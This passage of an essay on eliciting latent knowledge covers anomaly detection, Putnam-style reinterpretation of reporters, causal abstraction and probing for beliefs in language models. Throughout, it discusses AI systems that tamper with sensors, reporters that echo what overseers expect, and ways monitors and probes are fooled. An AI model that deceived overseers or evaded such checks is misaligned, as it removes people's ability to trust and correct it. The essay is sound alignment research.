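The difficulties so far come from having to define tampering or from needing a reporter that can recognise it. In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Christiano proposed a way to avoid both, which is to check whether a model's prediction has its usual cause inside the model. This method, called *mechanistic anomaly detection*, doesn't require translating the model's concepts into human ones.

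For the vault, it would work roughly like this:

1. The developers collect scenes in which the cameras show a diamond staying put, and in which it really does stay put.
2. They look for an explanation of why the predictor forecasts that pattern. The pattern is very specific. It involves millions of pixels, views from several angles that fit together, and a stone that looks the same from one frame to the next.
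3. When the predictor forecasts the same pattern for a new plan, they check whether the old explanation still accounts for it. If it doesn't, they raise an alarm.

The explanation has to come from the model's weights and the kinds of input it receives. "Because we trained it to match reality" doesn't count, because it applies to every correct prediction. In a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. In a cruder one, it might be that the model treats objects as permanent.

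More generally, let f(x) be some property of the model's output on input x, such as whether it predicts a safe-looking diamond, and let E[f] be the average of f over the training inputs. For a new input x*, the method is meant to determine how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the same mechanisms that make f vary in training. This differs from ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs, because a model can process an unusual input in the normal way or a familiar-looking one in an unusual way.

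Christiano gives a toy example from the Game of Life, in which two sensors each watch a single cell. In training, whenever the second sensor lights up exactly 200 steps after the first, it is because a *glider*, a small pattern that travels diagonally, has moved from one to the other. In a new case, two separate gliders happen to hit the sensors 200 steps apart. A different mechanism has produced the same readings, and a detector could flag the difference even if its developers had no concept of a glider.

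The fake diamond should also raise an alarm. A diamond normally looks the same from one video frame to the next because small disturbances can't dislodge its atoms. If a robber swaps it for a fake between two frames, that is a huge disturbance, and the picture stays the same because he studied the diamond and built a replica to match it. Christiano thinks this difference holds even if the replica is perfect down to the position of each atom. He suggests that if an action really did leave the diamond on camera for the normal reason, we might as well define it as "not stealing the diamond".

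This gives the pragmatist much of what he wants, because the developers no longer have to choose between rival translations of "diamond" or "tampering". But they now have to choose what counts as normal, and the training scenes largely determine that. Regardless of how well picture-cleaning software works, its touch-ups are part of the normal reason if it was running in those scenes, but may trigger an alarm if the owner installs it later.

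### False alarms and clever defences

Real models will usually have many reasons for predicting a safe-looking diamond, and the developers won't know which are bad. Christiano suggests choosing a small number ε that is larger than the total share of bad reasons in training. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the effect in training might then be the complete set of good ones. The developers raise an alarm if any such set fails to explain the new case.

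Suppose three reasons account for 90%, 9.5% and 0.5% of the safe-looking predictions in training, and ε is 1%. A set without the rarest reason still covers 99.5% of the predictions, so a new scene that depends entirely on that reason triggers an alarm. Leaving out the 9.5% reason instead reduces coverage to 90.5%, below the required 99%, so a scene that depends on that reason passes. The method fails if normal behaviour comes from a huge number of small causes. Christiano imagines a billion equally common reasons with ε at one in a billion, in which case even an ordinary scene could trigger an alarm.

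He considers false alarms about new situations more serious. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the training scenes, a clever defence that stops a thief is also an unusual reason for the diamond to stay on camera, and the method might flag it just as it would a hacked feed. In a comment on *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the forum user Vaniver argued that important cases will typically be like this, because people will usually want a powerful AI to do things for unusual reasons. That seems right for an AI that makes new plans. False alarms matter less where people can inspect each flagged case at leisure, though Christiano notes that even a temporary shutdown could sometimes cause a catastrophe.

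His suggested fix uses two sensors, such as the camera and the pressure plate. When the diamond is safe, its safety explains both readings, whether nobody tried to steal it or a clever defence stopped the thief. When a robber hacks both sensors, the readings share a cause only further back, in the robber's plan. The developers would therefore look for the closest common cause of the two readings and check whether it is the usual one. With a single sensor, the method has no second reading to compare, so it can't distinguish the diamond's safety from everything else on the causal path to the reading.

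The fix might fail to detect a good fake, although Christiano does not say so. A piece of glass with the right look and weight would also explain both readings. The histories would meet at "there is something on the pedestal that looks and weighs like the diamond", which is true of the fake. The developers could add a sensor that tests hardness, but a better fake might pass that test too. What the method identifies depends on which sensors the developers have, much as the questions Quine's linguist can settle depend on which situations he can ask about.

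### Mechanisms that nobody can tell apart

Even if tampering always involves a distinct mechanism, there might be no practical way to detect it. Christiano illustrates this worry with the Fermat test, a quick check for whether a number n is prime. The test takes a random whole number a smaller than n and checks whether aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Prime numbers always pass, and nearly all other numbers usually fail. But a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice of a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting one from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560.

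Someone who picks large numbers at random will almost never find a Carmichael number. But if he searches for a number above 3 that always passes the test and is divisible by 3, he will find only Carmichael numbers, because no prime above 3 is divisible by 3. This illustrates Steiner's point about search with a case that isn't vague, since 561, one of the numbers he could find, is plainly not prime.

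Mathematicians had no efficient test that caught Carmichael numbers until the 1970s. Christiano fears that training might similarly produce a predictor that forecasts happy faces on camera, without producing any efficient way to tell real people from a hacked feed. In that case, rewarding honest answers wouldn't help, because training can't find a reporter that doesn't exist. Studying the model's internals wouldn't help either, because in some sense the model itself wouldn't know which it was predicting. He still considers this his problem to address, because an AI could act competently on such forecasts and disempower everyone.

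He had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that nobody knew how to distinguish efficiently. But he gave only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. This obstacle is separate from indeterminacy. The owner can't get the answer even though the question has a definite one and every acceptable translation might agree on what the question means.

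As a fallback, Christiano considers making sensors so robust that tampering with them is harder than doing the job properly. AI systems could help design these sensors. He finds this plausible but frightening, because only the balance of physical power would stop the most capable systems from tampering.

### Where the approach stands

Experiments partly support the idea. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tested detectors on models they had trained to behave oddly in certain situations. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

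The theory has moved more slowly. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher giving his own view lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan and says it is "mostly on the back burner". He writes that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that he can't begin to say how it would work, although many of his colleagues are still optimistic.

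ARC now concentrates on explaining why models perform well. A commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* who had recently returned to ARC wrote that ARC had much clearer answers to most of the open questions about this in 2026 than in 2025. Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026, and in *Returning to ARC* he puts the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10%. He still believes explanations would let developers train models based on what causes the sensor readings. But ARC has done little recent work on this, because it expects finding the explanations to be the bottleneck. Without an explanation of why the diamond normally appears on camera, developers have nothing to compare a new scene with.

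## The objection that almost any answer can be interpreted as true

Until someone finds such explanations, developers who want answers need a reporter that translates. Some critics think translation has a deeper problem than unclear words like "tampering". They argue from mathematical logic that if nothing restricts what words refer to, one can interpret almost any set of answers as true, including a false assurance that the diamond is safe.

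### Making a false theory true

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam developed the argument in the late 1970s, and a fellow philosopher, David Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, restated it in order to refute it. It has roughly three premises:

1. If a set of sentences is consistent, then some collection of objects and some interpretation of the words make all the sentences true. Kurt Gödel proved this for first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not".
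2. If the world contains as many objects as that collection, we can pair them off and carry the interpretation across, so that every sentence is true of the world.
3. Nothing settles what our words refer to except our intention that our whole theory should come out true.

It follows that a consistent theory can hardly be false, whatever the world is like.

In the example of the four-cell vault, suppose a thief has carried the diamond from the pedestal (cell 1) into the street (cell 4). Someone insists that the pedestal holds the diamond and the street doesn't. Both claims are true if "the pedestal" refers to cell 4 and "the street" to cell 1. This goes further than Quine's proxy functions, which relabel everything in advance and so leave false sentences false. Here, someone chooses the labels after seeing where the diamond is, so that the answer comes out true. The only limit is the number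 of objects, since no relabelling can make it true that the vault has five cells.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, the argument leaves people who believe in a mind-independent world with two options. Either a theory could pass every conceivable test and still be false, or words like "cat" are massively indeterminate. Putnam thought both were absurd. The first seems less absurd given the example of a thief who can fool every sensor. Lewis accepted the first option and concluded that the third premise must be wrong.

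### From theories to reporters

A critic on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, applied the argument to ELK. In his version, the sentences are the teacher's answers in training, and the objects are parts of the predictor's network. The reporter is a dictionary that pairs words like "diamond" with those parts. Training searches for a dictionary that makes the teacher's answers true, and many dictionaries might do so. A scrambled one could pair "diamond" with the predictor's representation of eggs, if the eggs happened to behave in a way that made those answers true.

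He assumes that every reporter is honest in the sense that it never changes the truth value its dictionary gives to a sentence, but that doesn't help much. Speakers of English and French can object to a bad translation between their languages, but the predictor can't, so if the teacher makes a mistake, training favours a dictionary under which the mistake is true.

More data would eliminate many scrambled dictionaries, because few things in the physical world share exactly the same structure. But the critic describes two kinds of reporter that could survive. A *second-hand simulator* finds the predictor's own model of human thinking, if it has one, and reads the answers from that. He considers this a lesser problem, since not every predictor models humans. He is more worried about what he calls *Gödelizers*, which work in two steps:

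1. Work out what the teacher would say.
2. Construct an interpretation of the predictor's network that makes it true.

Logicians have long had procedures for the second step. After a perfect swap, the teacher would say that the diamond is on the pedestal, so a Gödelizer interprets "diamond" and "pedestal" as referring to some parts of the network that make this statement true, and reports "yes". The reporter gives the owner the same answer as a human simulator, even though it is technically translating.

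The critic concedes that it may seem odd for a reporter to carry out the second step, but he thinks training might produce a procedure for building such interpretations without ever modelling the teacher explicitly. He considers this possibility worth researching. He adds that a Gödelizer doesn't have to use the same dictionary for two questions about one scene.

Requiring one fixed dictionary would remove much of this freedom, but not all of it. The predictor's state contains a forecast of the video, so a fixed dictionary could define "the diamond is there" as "a person watching this forecast would think the diamond is there". That definition still gives the wrong answer after a swap. So I think the logical argument adds little to the original worry about human simulators, except to show that a reporter can translate the predictor's state with a fixed dictionary and still be useless.

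The Alignment Research Center gives a similar counterexample, in which a reporter treats the predictor's state as a source of random numbers. It uses the numbers to pick a possible world that fits what people can observe, then describes that world. Its answers depend on the predictor's state but not on what that state represents. This reporter is much simpler and faster than the direct translator whenever the human simulator is.

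### Reporting beliefs instead of the truth

One response is to train the reporter to give answers that are really true of the vault, not just true on some interpretation. The critic thinks this is the wrong target. Nobody has a precise definition of truth in this sense, and a reporter that always found it would have to do a great deal of science. It would also hide the predictor's errors. If the predictor wrongly expects the diamond to survive a fire, this reporter answers "no" to "Will the diamond survive?", and the owner never learns that the predictor expected it to. The critic would prefer an *interpreter*, which reports what the predictor believes whether or not the belief is correct.

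People can use an interpreter to learn whether an AI is trying to do what they want, which is his main concern. The owner of the vault needs more, because he can also lose the diamond if the predictor makes an honest mistake.

The critic also points out that a faithful interpreter can leave out something important. In 1763, people used one word, "jade", for both jadeite and nephrite, which chemists would distinguish a century later. Suppose a vault holds jadeite, which turns out to be the mineral that matters, and a plan will chemically convert it into nephrite. The owner asks whether the jade is still there, and the interpreter says "yes" without mentioning the conversion.

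His remedy is for the reporter to consider the ways people might later refine the word "jade". If the answer depends heavily on the refinement, the reporter warns that something has happened beyond people's present understanding. The reporter shouldn't just switch to a future vocabulary, because the owner would misunderstand it. If the owner calls his moonshine "water", and a robber swaps it for real water, a reporter using the better definition will tell him that his bottle of water is still there.

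The jade case is awkward for narrow elicitation. A modern chemist who understood what was happening would find the question ambiguous, so the restriction excludes it, but the owner in 1763 cannot know that.

### Learning from people who read networks

To keep training from allowing any interpretation of the network, the critic proposes grading the reporter against experts in *mechanistic interpretability*, who try to work out what the parts of a neural network compute. The reporter would answer questions about specified pieces of the predictor, small and large, and its answers would be compared with what these experts conclude after using all their tools. With luck, the reporter would learn their methods and apply them to pieces they haven't studied.

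He would also have the reporter follow the network through training. The name "Neptune" refers to Neptune partly because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846 and later speakers passed it on. Similarly, if developers know that the next batch of training data is about cats, they can watch for a new cat-recognising component and track it as the network grows. This history could distinguish between interpretations that fit the finished network equally well. In the same way, an unlabelled diagram of the solar system might pass for a diagram of an atom, but someone who watched it being drawn could tell which it was.

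The critic acknowledges that interpretability needs much more work and that the reporter would copy the experts' systematic mistakes. When a piece of the network is too complicated for the experts, the reporter might also simulate an expert instead of describing what the piece represents. The proposal is still an improvement, because an expert who can look inside the predictor is harder to fool than a person who only watches the screen.

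### Are some interpretations more natural?

Lewis thought that the world rules out most interpretations. Following a suggestion by G. H. Merrill, he held that some things and groups of things are better candidates for reference because their boundaries follow real similarities and differences in nature. Silver things are a better group than metal things, and metal things are better than green things. A much worse candidate is the single object made up of the coffee in his cup, a nearby sparrow, his left shoe and the ink in his sentence. Words can refer to that object, as Lewis's own description does, but an interpretation needs a good reason to choose it. On his view, the right interpretation balances making people's theory true against giving their words natural referents, so a consistent theory can still be false.

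Putnam argued that any proposed constraint on reference, such as that it must follow natural boundaries or causal links, adds sentences to the theory. Those sentences are "just more theory", and one can find an interpretation that makes them true as well. Lewis replied that an interpretation has to satisfy the constraint itself, rather than make the *description* of the constraint true.

Lewis wasn't writing about reporters, but this difference has practical consequences for them. Suppose developers add the sentence "My answers reflect what the predictor represents" to the training answers. A Gödelizer can find an interpretation that makes that sentence true too. But if the developers calculate a penalty from the network itself and discard reporters that score badly, a bad reporter can't get through by having its answers reinterpreted.

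It is less clear what to penalise. Simplicity is the obvious substitute for naturalness, because penalising complexity would stop "diamond" from corresponding to a long, arbitrary list of network parts. But Lewis's natural boundaries are in the world, not in the network, and a predictor made of tangled correlations might represent a natural object in a very messy way. The penalty would then count against the direct translator, and the human simulator might be simpler.

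Lewis's constraint also doesn't guarantee a unique interpretation. Suppose a detective introduces the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain crimes, and two people fit the description almost equally well. The name is then indeterminate between them. Lewis accepted *moderate* indeterminacy of this kind, in which the rival interpretations have much in common, and rejected only *radical* indeterminacy, in which any interpretation is acceptable.

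### Testing causes inside the network

Many philosophers would instead require a causal connection between a word and what it refers to. Developers can test for something similar inside a predictor using *causal abstraction*. They write down a simple algorithm that the network might be following, which includes a variable such as whether the diamond is present. They run the network on two inputs, copy the part of its state that supposedly holds the variable from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Since the variable may be spread over many neurons, they first train an *alignment map*, which re-expresses the state in new coordinates, and do the copying in those coordinates.

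If the alignment map can be any reversible function, the test excludes almost nothing. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any network then passes for any algorithm, given five assumptions:

- there are at most countably many possible inputs;
- every layer keeps all the information about the input;
- in every layer, some state would produce each possible output;
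- the algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the network's layers;
- the network gets the task right.

Their experiments suggest that the last assumption may not be necessary. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a competent model completes with "Juana". Language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, could be interpreted as perfectly following an algorithm for this task. A causal requirement therefore rules out little by itself if the dictionary is unrestricted.

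The proof shows only that a suitable map exists, and finding one that works on new cases is harder. Sutter and colleagues found that their maps failed on names that hadn't appeared in training. Linear maps, which could only rotate the state in this experiment, came close to passing only when the model was fully trained. So limiting the map and testing it on new cases restores some of the method's value.

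Even linear maps can mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a language model whose state has one direction that separates sentences about men from sentences about women, and another that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. The model doesn't use the first direction to set the second, but an alignment map can link them, so that copying "woman" into a sentence about a man changes "is" to "are". The model then passes the test for a rule of grammar that it doesn't follow. They prove that such a map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly, another controls the output, and the gaps are wide enough. They also found maps like this in real models.

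The same thing can happen with a hypothesis more plausible than that rule of grammar. Sutter and colleagues looked for a "carry the one" variable in a language model that adds two-digit numbers. Using their map, they found one, and by changing it they could turn 27 + 64 = 91 into 81. When they removed the two dimensions of the state that the map had picked out, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. This suggests that the model had hardly relied on those dimensions, though networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

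A developer who changes a state in the predictor and sees the diamond vanish from the forecast has therefore learned less than it seems. The developer also needs to show that the predictor uses this state when nobody intervenes. Removing the state should make the forecasts worse, and the result should hold in scenes unlike those used to find the state. These extra tests would reject many false translations, though Sutter and colleagues don't claim that any set of tests is sufficient.

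### Codes and crosswords

The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted that radically different interpretations would survive enough evidence. He built a small crossword with two complete solutions to illustrate Quine's thesis, but such puzzles are hard to make, especially with larger grids. Code-breakers similarly rely on longer messages having fewer possible solutions. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, but Claude Shannon calculated in the 1940s that about 30 letters of coded English are usually enough to leave only one sensible reading.

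This works because the key is short compared with the messages it decodes. If the key is random, as long as the message, and used only once, then one possible key turns the coded text into "diamond safe" and another turns it into "diamond gone". More messages don't help, since each has its own key. A Gödelizer that builds a new dictionary for every answer has the same problem. Dennett's point therefore applies to reporters only if developers can make them use one compact dictionary everywhere.

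It also assumes that a wrong solution can fit each new clue only by luck. Suppose there are a trillion wrong dictionaries, and each has an even chance of fitting any given clue. After 60 independent clues, the chance that any of them still fits is about one in a million. But the human simulator predicts what people who only saw the screen would say, so more clues from those people never exclude it.

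Many rival explanations can fit even a tiny network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then searched exhaustively for explanations of how the network did this. They found 85 parts of the network that could each do the whole job alone, and each part could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 ways to match them to the network, and both algorithms passed the causal test perfectly.

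Widening the layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, as Dennett would expect, but the decline stopped being statistically significant after four gates. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so very little constrained the interpretation of these networks. Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they agree on the algorithm but place it in different neurons, which often wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted an answer. But they also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that recognises handwritten digits, so the problem isn't limited to XOR.

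Another response, a pragmatic one, is that several explanations are fine if each one lets people predict and control the network. For XOR, all the explanations predict the same output, but they can disagree about whether a particular neuron computes "or". ELK is about the second kind of question, so agreement about outputs isn't enough for the owner.

### When two models must share a variable

The most hopeful result is Wentworth and Lorell's theorem that some variables, which they call *natural latents*, must translate between two models of the world. The guarantee also holds approximately. For example, suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this with the same coin. Either batch nearly always reveals the majority result of the other, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then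 implies that any model that fully explains the connection between the batches determines the majority result to within about 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit for a pure guess.

They also show that no weaker condition would be enough. If one agent's variable can't be worked out from the first batch alone, another agent could use the first batch itself as its explanatory variable, since that trivially explains any connection between the two batches. The first agent's variable would then not be a function of the other agent's.

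The theorem's assumptions are hard to meet in ELK. Both models must make the same predictions about at least two parts of the world, and must divide the world into those parts in the same way. Developers want a predictor because it forecasts better than people do, so its predictions may match people's only in ordinary scenes. Natural latents also don't always exist.

Even where a natural latent exists, the theorem guarantees that there is a translation but doesn't identify it. Wentworth and Lorell note that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. A Gödelizer could pair "diamond" with something else. The theorem therefore counters the claim that shared concepts need not exist, but not the claim that training may miss them. Developers could use the theorem to look for suitable variables, and then favour reporters that use them.

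### What the owner's questions escape

Suppose a thief has put a screen in front of the camera, and the owner asks whether anything is blocking the view. A reporter answers "no", and a logician finds an interpretation of the network on which this is true. The owner still loses his diamond, because he understood the answer as ordinary English. If Putnam's argument made English radically indeterminate, it would apply equally to a human guard's report, yet nobody concludes that questioning guards is pointless. The argument has more force against the reporter's translation of the predictor's states into English, because English words have a history of use, while those states have no established translation.

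Decision-relevant questions remove Lewis's moderate indeterminacy in many cases, such as disagreements about the diamond's setting, but that indeterminacy is harmless. The owner's questions do not by themselves exclude the radical alternatives, since a Gödelizer can interpret "There is no screen" as true as easily as any claim about beauty or justice.

Asking about a screen instead of a diamond does make the rest of the problem easier to work on. A screen has many observable effects, so developers can test a compact dictionary against far more evidence than they could for a vague question. They can also check that the states the dictionary relies on matter to the predictor's ordinary forecasts. Even for a screen, it is an open question whether such tests would exclude every human simulator and still leave a direct translator.

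## The objection that the model has no definite beliefs to report

Testing a dictionary against a predictor's internal states assumes there is something definite to translate. A witness who denies that a theft happened is lying if she believes it did, and an honest answer would report that belief. A predictor's internal state, however, consists only of numbers. Several accounts of what it "believes" might fit those numbers equally well, or none might fit. In either case, "what the model knows" would not refer to anything definite, and developers would have no target for training a reporter.

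### Interpreting a stranger

Davidson asked in the 1970s how someone could understand a speaker from scratch, a task he named *radical interpretation*. Unlike Quine's radical translation, it requires the interpreter to work out the speaker's beliefs as well as her meanings. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, his evidence is which sentences she holds true and when. For example, she holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near her. But whether she holds it true depends on both what the sentence means and what she believes about the weather, so he has two unknowns and only one kind of evidence. Davidson's solution was a *principle of charity*, under which the interpreter assumes that her beliefs are mostly sensible by his own standards, works out what her words mean on that assumption, and revises his view of her beliefs and meanings as he hears more.

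In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) gave the interpreter much more to work with. He imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the charges of his particles, along with his history and what he would do in other circumstances. Lewis asked how these facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means, not how we could find this out in practice.

He proposed six constraints, all drawn from common sense. We should interpret Karl as believing roughly what we would have believed with his evidence and training, including any mistakes. His beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. The other four constraints concern language: Karl normally tries to speak truly, his speech normally reveals his beliefs, his sentences get their meanings from reasonably simple rules, and his beliefs stay the same whichever language we report them in.

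For Lewis, these constraints define belief. A system of beliefs, desires and meanings is Karl's if it more or less fits them. On this view, known as *interpretationism*, to have a belief is to be well interpreted as having it. The belief doesn't have to be written as a sentence somewhere in Karl's brain, which makes the view attractive as an account of belief in neural networks.

It also allows ties. Suppose a speaker calls emeralds "blue". Her interpreter can decide that she means green by "blue" and has a true belief about emeralds, or that she means blue and has a false one. Davidson thought that nothing would settle which interpretation is right, even though "That emerald is blue" is true on one and false on the other. Lewis accepted that ties could arise when no interpretation fits all the constraints and several compromises are equally good, but he refused to accept that two very different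 sets of beliefs could both fit perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he wrote, it would only show that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. He called this a credo and gave little argument for it.

A similar tie could arise in the vault. A predictor might have an internal state that is active whenever the camera is about to show a diamond. In every training scene where this state was active, the diamond was there. After a perfect swap, the state is active again. On one interpretation, the predictor falsely believes that the diamond is on the pedestal. On another, it truly believes that the camera will show a diamond. A simple principle of charity, which favours true beliefs, supports the second interpretation. Lewis's version of the principle is more tolerant of the first, because anyone who had seen only the video would make the same mistake.

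Neither philosopher discussed such a case, but it shows that a tie between interpretations of a model's beliefs can affect decisions. If the reporter uses the interpretation about the diamond, it answers "The diamond is there" and the owner runs the plan. If it uses the interpretation about the picture, it answers that the predictor has no view about the diamond, and the owner sends an inspector. The tie is easier to break if the predictor also has a state that tracks the swap and uses that state in its forecasts. Interpreting the predictor as believing that the diamond is there would then make its beliefs inconsistent, which counts against that interpretation.

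### Looking for beliefs in language models

Some sceptics had argued that a language model can't have beliefs because it only predicts the next word. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) replied that this confuses a system's goal with its means of achieving it. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs beliefs about companies to make one. Similarly, tracking what is true might help a model predict text. They added that forming beliefs isn't useful in some environments, so whether a language model has them is "largely an empirical matter".

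Their experiments tested two ways to find such beliefs with a *probe*, a small separate model that reads part of a network's internal state and outputs a probability that a sentence is true. They used LLaMA 30b, a language model from Meta. For one method, they trained probes on sentences labelled true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", and tested them on subjects left out of training. The probes classified about 81–83% of scientific facts correctly. When the researchers negated these sentences, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 53–60%.

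The other method needs no labels. It gives the probe a sentence and its negation, and penalises the probe if the two probabilities don't add up to 1 or if neither is close to 0. The probes learned to meet these conditions almost perfectly, but their accuracy was only 50–57%. In two of the three layers tested, they had mostly learned to detect negation. Whether or not the sentences were true, the probes gave those without a negation an average probability of at least 0.97 and those with one an average of at most 0.04.

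Levinstein and Herrmann argue that better data would not fully solve the problem. Researchers can train and test a probe only on sentences they can label with confidence, and many other properties, such as "true and easy to verify online" or "accepted by scientists", coincide with truth on those sentences. If some labels are wrong, a probe that detects "commonly believed" may score better than one that detects truth. Checking for logical consistency doesn't isolate truth either, because a probe for "true and widely believed" can also pass. For any sentence, the probability that it is both and the probability that it is not both must add up to 1.

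This is the same advantage the human simulator has, but in a model that people can question in words. The results show that these probes had not found the model's beliefs, but they don't show that the model had none.

### Four standards for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for what would count as finding a belief in a model. The right-hand column applies them to the vault.

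| Standard | Requirement | Example in the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded beliefs are mostly true where the model should know the answer | The answers are right in scenes that people can check |
| Coherence | The beliefs fit together logically and survive rewording | "The lens is covered" and "The lens is clear" get opposite answers |
| Uniformity | The same decoding method works across subjects | A method developed for questions about doors also works for screens |
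| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its output | Removing the state that tracks a screen makes the forecasts worse |

Each standard is a matter of degree. Accuracy and coherence have roots in radical interpretation, since Davidson and Lewis thought we could make sense of someone only by finding her mostly right and mostly consistent. The standard of use is harder to check for beliefs than for grammar. If researchers change a model's representation of a subject from plural to singular, they know that "is" should become more likely than "are". The effect of changing a belief is harder to predict, because truthful and deceptive models both do better with true beliefs but use them to produce very different answers.

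Uniformity depends partly on the people doing the decoding. Herrmann and Levinstein include it for practical reasons, because a representation that took a different form for every subject would be of little use. They mention weak evidence that models lack it, since the pattern that marks truth seems to differ between positive and negative sentences about cities. Better tools might find a uniform method where today's probes can't, and a model could then count as having beliefs without having changed.

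This makes sense if, as they say, the aim is to decide when talk of belief is useful. They say that if no representation met the standards, attributing beliefs to language models would probably not help much. If one did, people could use it to check a model's honesty on subjects where they don't know the answers.

In the vault example, however, the standards do not decide between the two interpretations. The state that occurs when the camera shows a diamond is accurate in every scene people can check, and the predictor uses it. Both interpretations can do well on all four standards because the data do not include the scenes that would distinguish them.

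More recent studies provide some evidence that language models have beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, found that larger models more often give consistent answers to related questions about what they believe. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin (2026) inferred a single degree of belief from a model's outputs, tested whether it helped to predict the model's responses to new prompts, and found it useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs. This is the kind of evidence an interpretationist looks for, and it weakens any general claim that models have no beliefs. It is less useful for a video predictor, which makes no assertions and takes no bets. A belief inferred from outputs could also be about what people will accept as true.

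### Keeping a log of a model's thoughts

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sets a more ambitious goal. He argues that we need to know a system's *propositional attitudes* (states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case) and not just which concepts are active in it. A system that represents "kill" and "humans" might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". A system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or want one to happen.

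Chalmers's central challenge is *thought logging*, building a second system that takes in the full computational details of an AI and lists its attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record a goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move would win, and then a goal of making that move. A complete log may be impossible, because anyone who believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it. He suggests logging only active attitudes, or searching for those that meet some criterion. A reporter that answers the owner's questions does something similar to such a search.

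To produce a log, developers need principles that connect computations with attitudes. Chalmers divides the main candidates into two groups:

- *Information*: a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions. A unit that normally responds to cats represents cats.
- *Use*: a state represents whatever it helps the system to deal with. If strengthening a unit makes the system seek out cats, that is evidence that it represents cats.

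He notes that information works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas like democracy. Use works better for them but often leaves "many indeterminacies", so philosophers increasingly combine the two.

Chalmers makes room for indeterminacy but doesn't offer a general solution to it. He thinks there are multiple notions of belief, so disputes about whether a system "really" believes something are partly verbal. When a model's answers change with the wording of the question, he suggests treating it like a person who is partway between believing and not believing something, or who believes it only in certain contexts. He also proposes *generalized* propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have a goal of 70.

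The thermostat example avoids arguments about minds, but it has the same ambiguity as the vault example. If someone holds a candle under the thermostat in a cold room, we could say that it wrongly represents the room as hot or that it correctly represents its own sensor as hot. Dropping the requirement for a mind doesn't settle which reading is right. The owner of the house can still ask how often the room is warm when the thermostat reads 70, and whether anyone is holding a candle under it.

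### Translating between private points of view

In *ELK Thought Dump*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski explained why translation looks puzzling for a predictor. Developers judge a predictor only by how well it forecasts its own sensor readings, so its hypotheses can take any form that produces good forecasts, much as someone might describe a room using only "left" and "right". Demski calls this a *first-person perspective*. Two agents with different sensors could each develop such a private language, and it isn't clear what it would mean to translate between the two languages.

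People usually solve this by moving to a shared description. "The door is on my left" depends on which way I'm facing, but anyone can easily use "The door is to the west." Demski calls this a *third-person perspective*. If Alice wants to know whether Bob's beliefs are true, she can translate both his beliefs and her own into the shared language and compare them, though this doesn't check his beliefs directly against the world. This account also doesn't explain what makes a translation into the shared language a good one, which is what matters most for ELK.

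For an answer, Demski turns to the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. According to Nozick, someone knows a fact p if four conditions hold:

1. p is true.
2. She believes p.
3. If p were not true, she would not believe it.
4. If p were true, she would believe it.

Her belief then *tracks the truth* of p. Demski reads "if p were not true" differently. Suppose a predictor sees someone push the first domino in a long row. It seems to know that the last one will fall. But if someone were secretly holding up the last domino, the predictor would still predict that it will fall, so it fails the third condition. Demski therefore uses conditional probabilities. Among cases where the last domino doesn't fall, usually nobody pushed the first one, and in those cases the predictor wouldn't predict that the last one will fall.

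Overseers can't check whether p is true when the facts are hidden, and finding out what the predictor believes is the problem they are trying to solve. Demski combines the other two conditions into a correlation between a fact and the reporter's statement of it. He argues that establishing a high correlation is "both necessary and sufficient" for us to trust the reporter. He adds that people must distinguish a high correlation in training from one once the system is in use.

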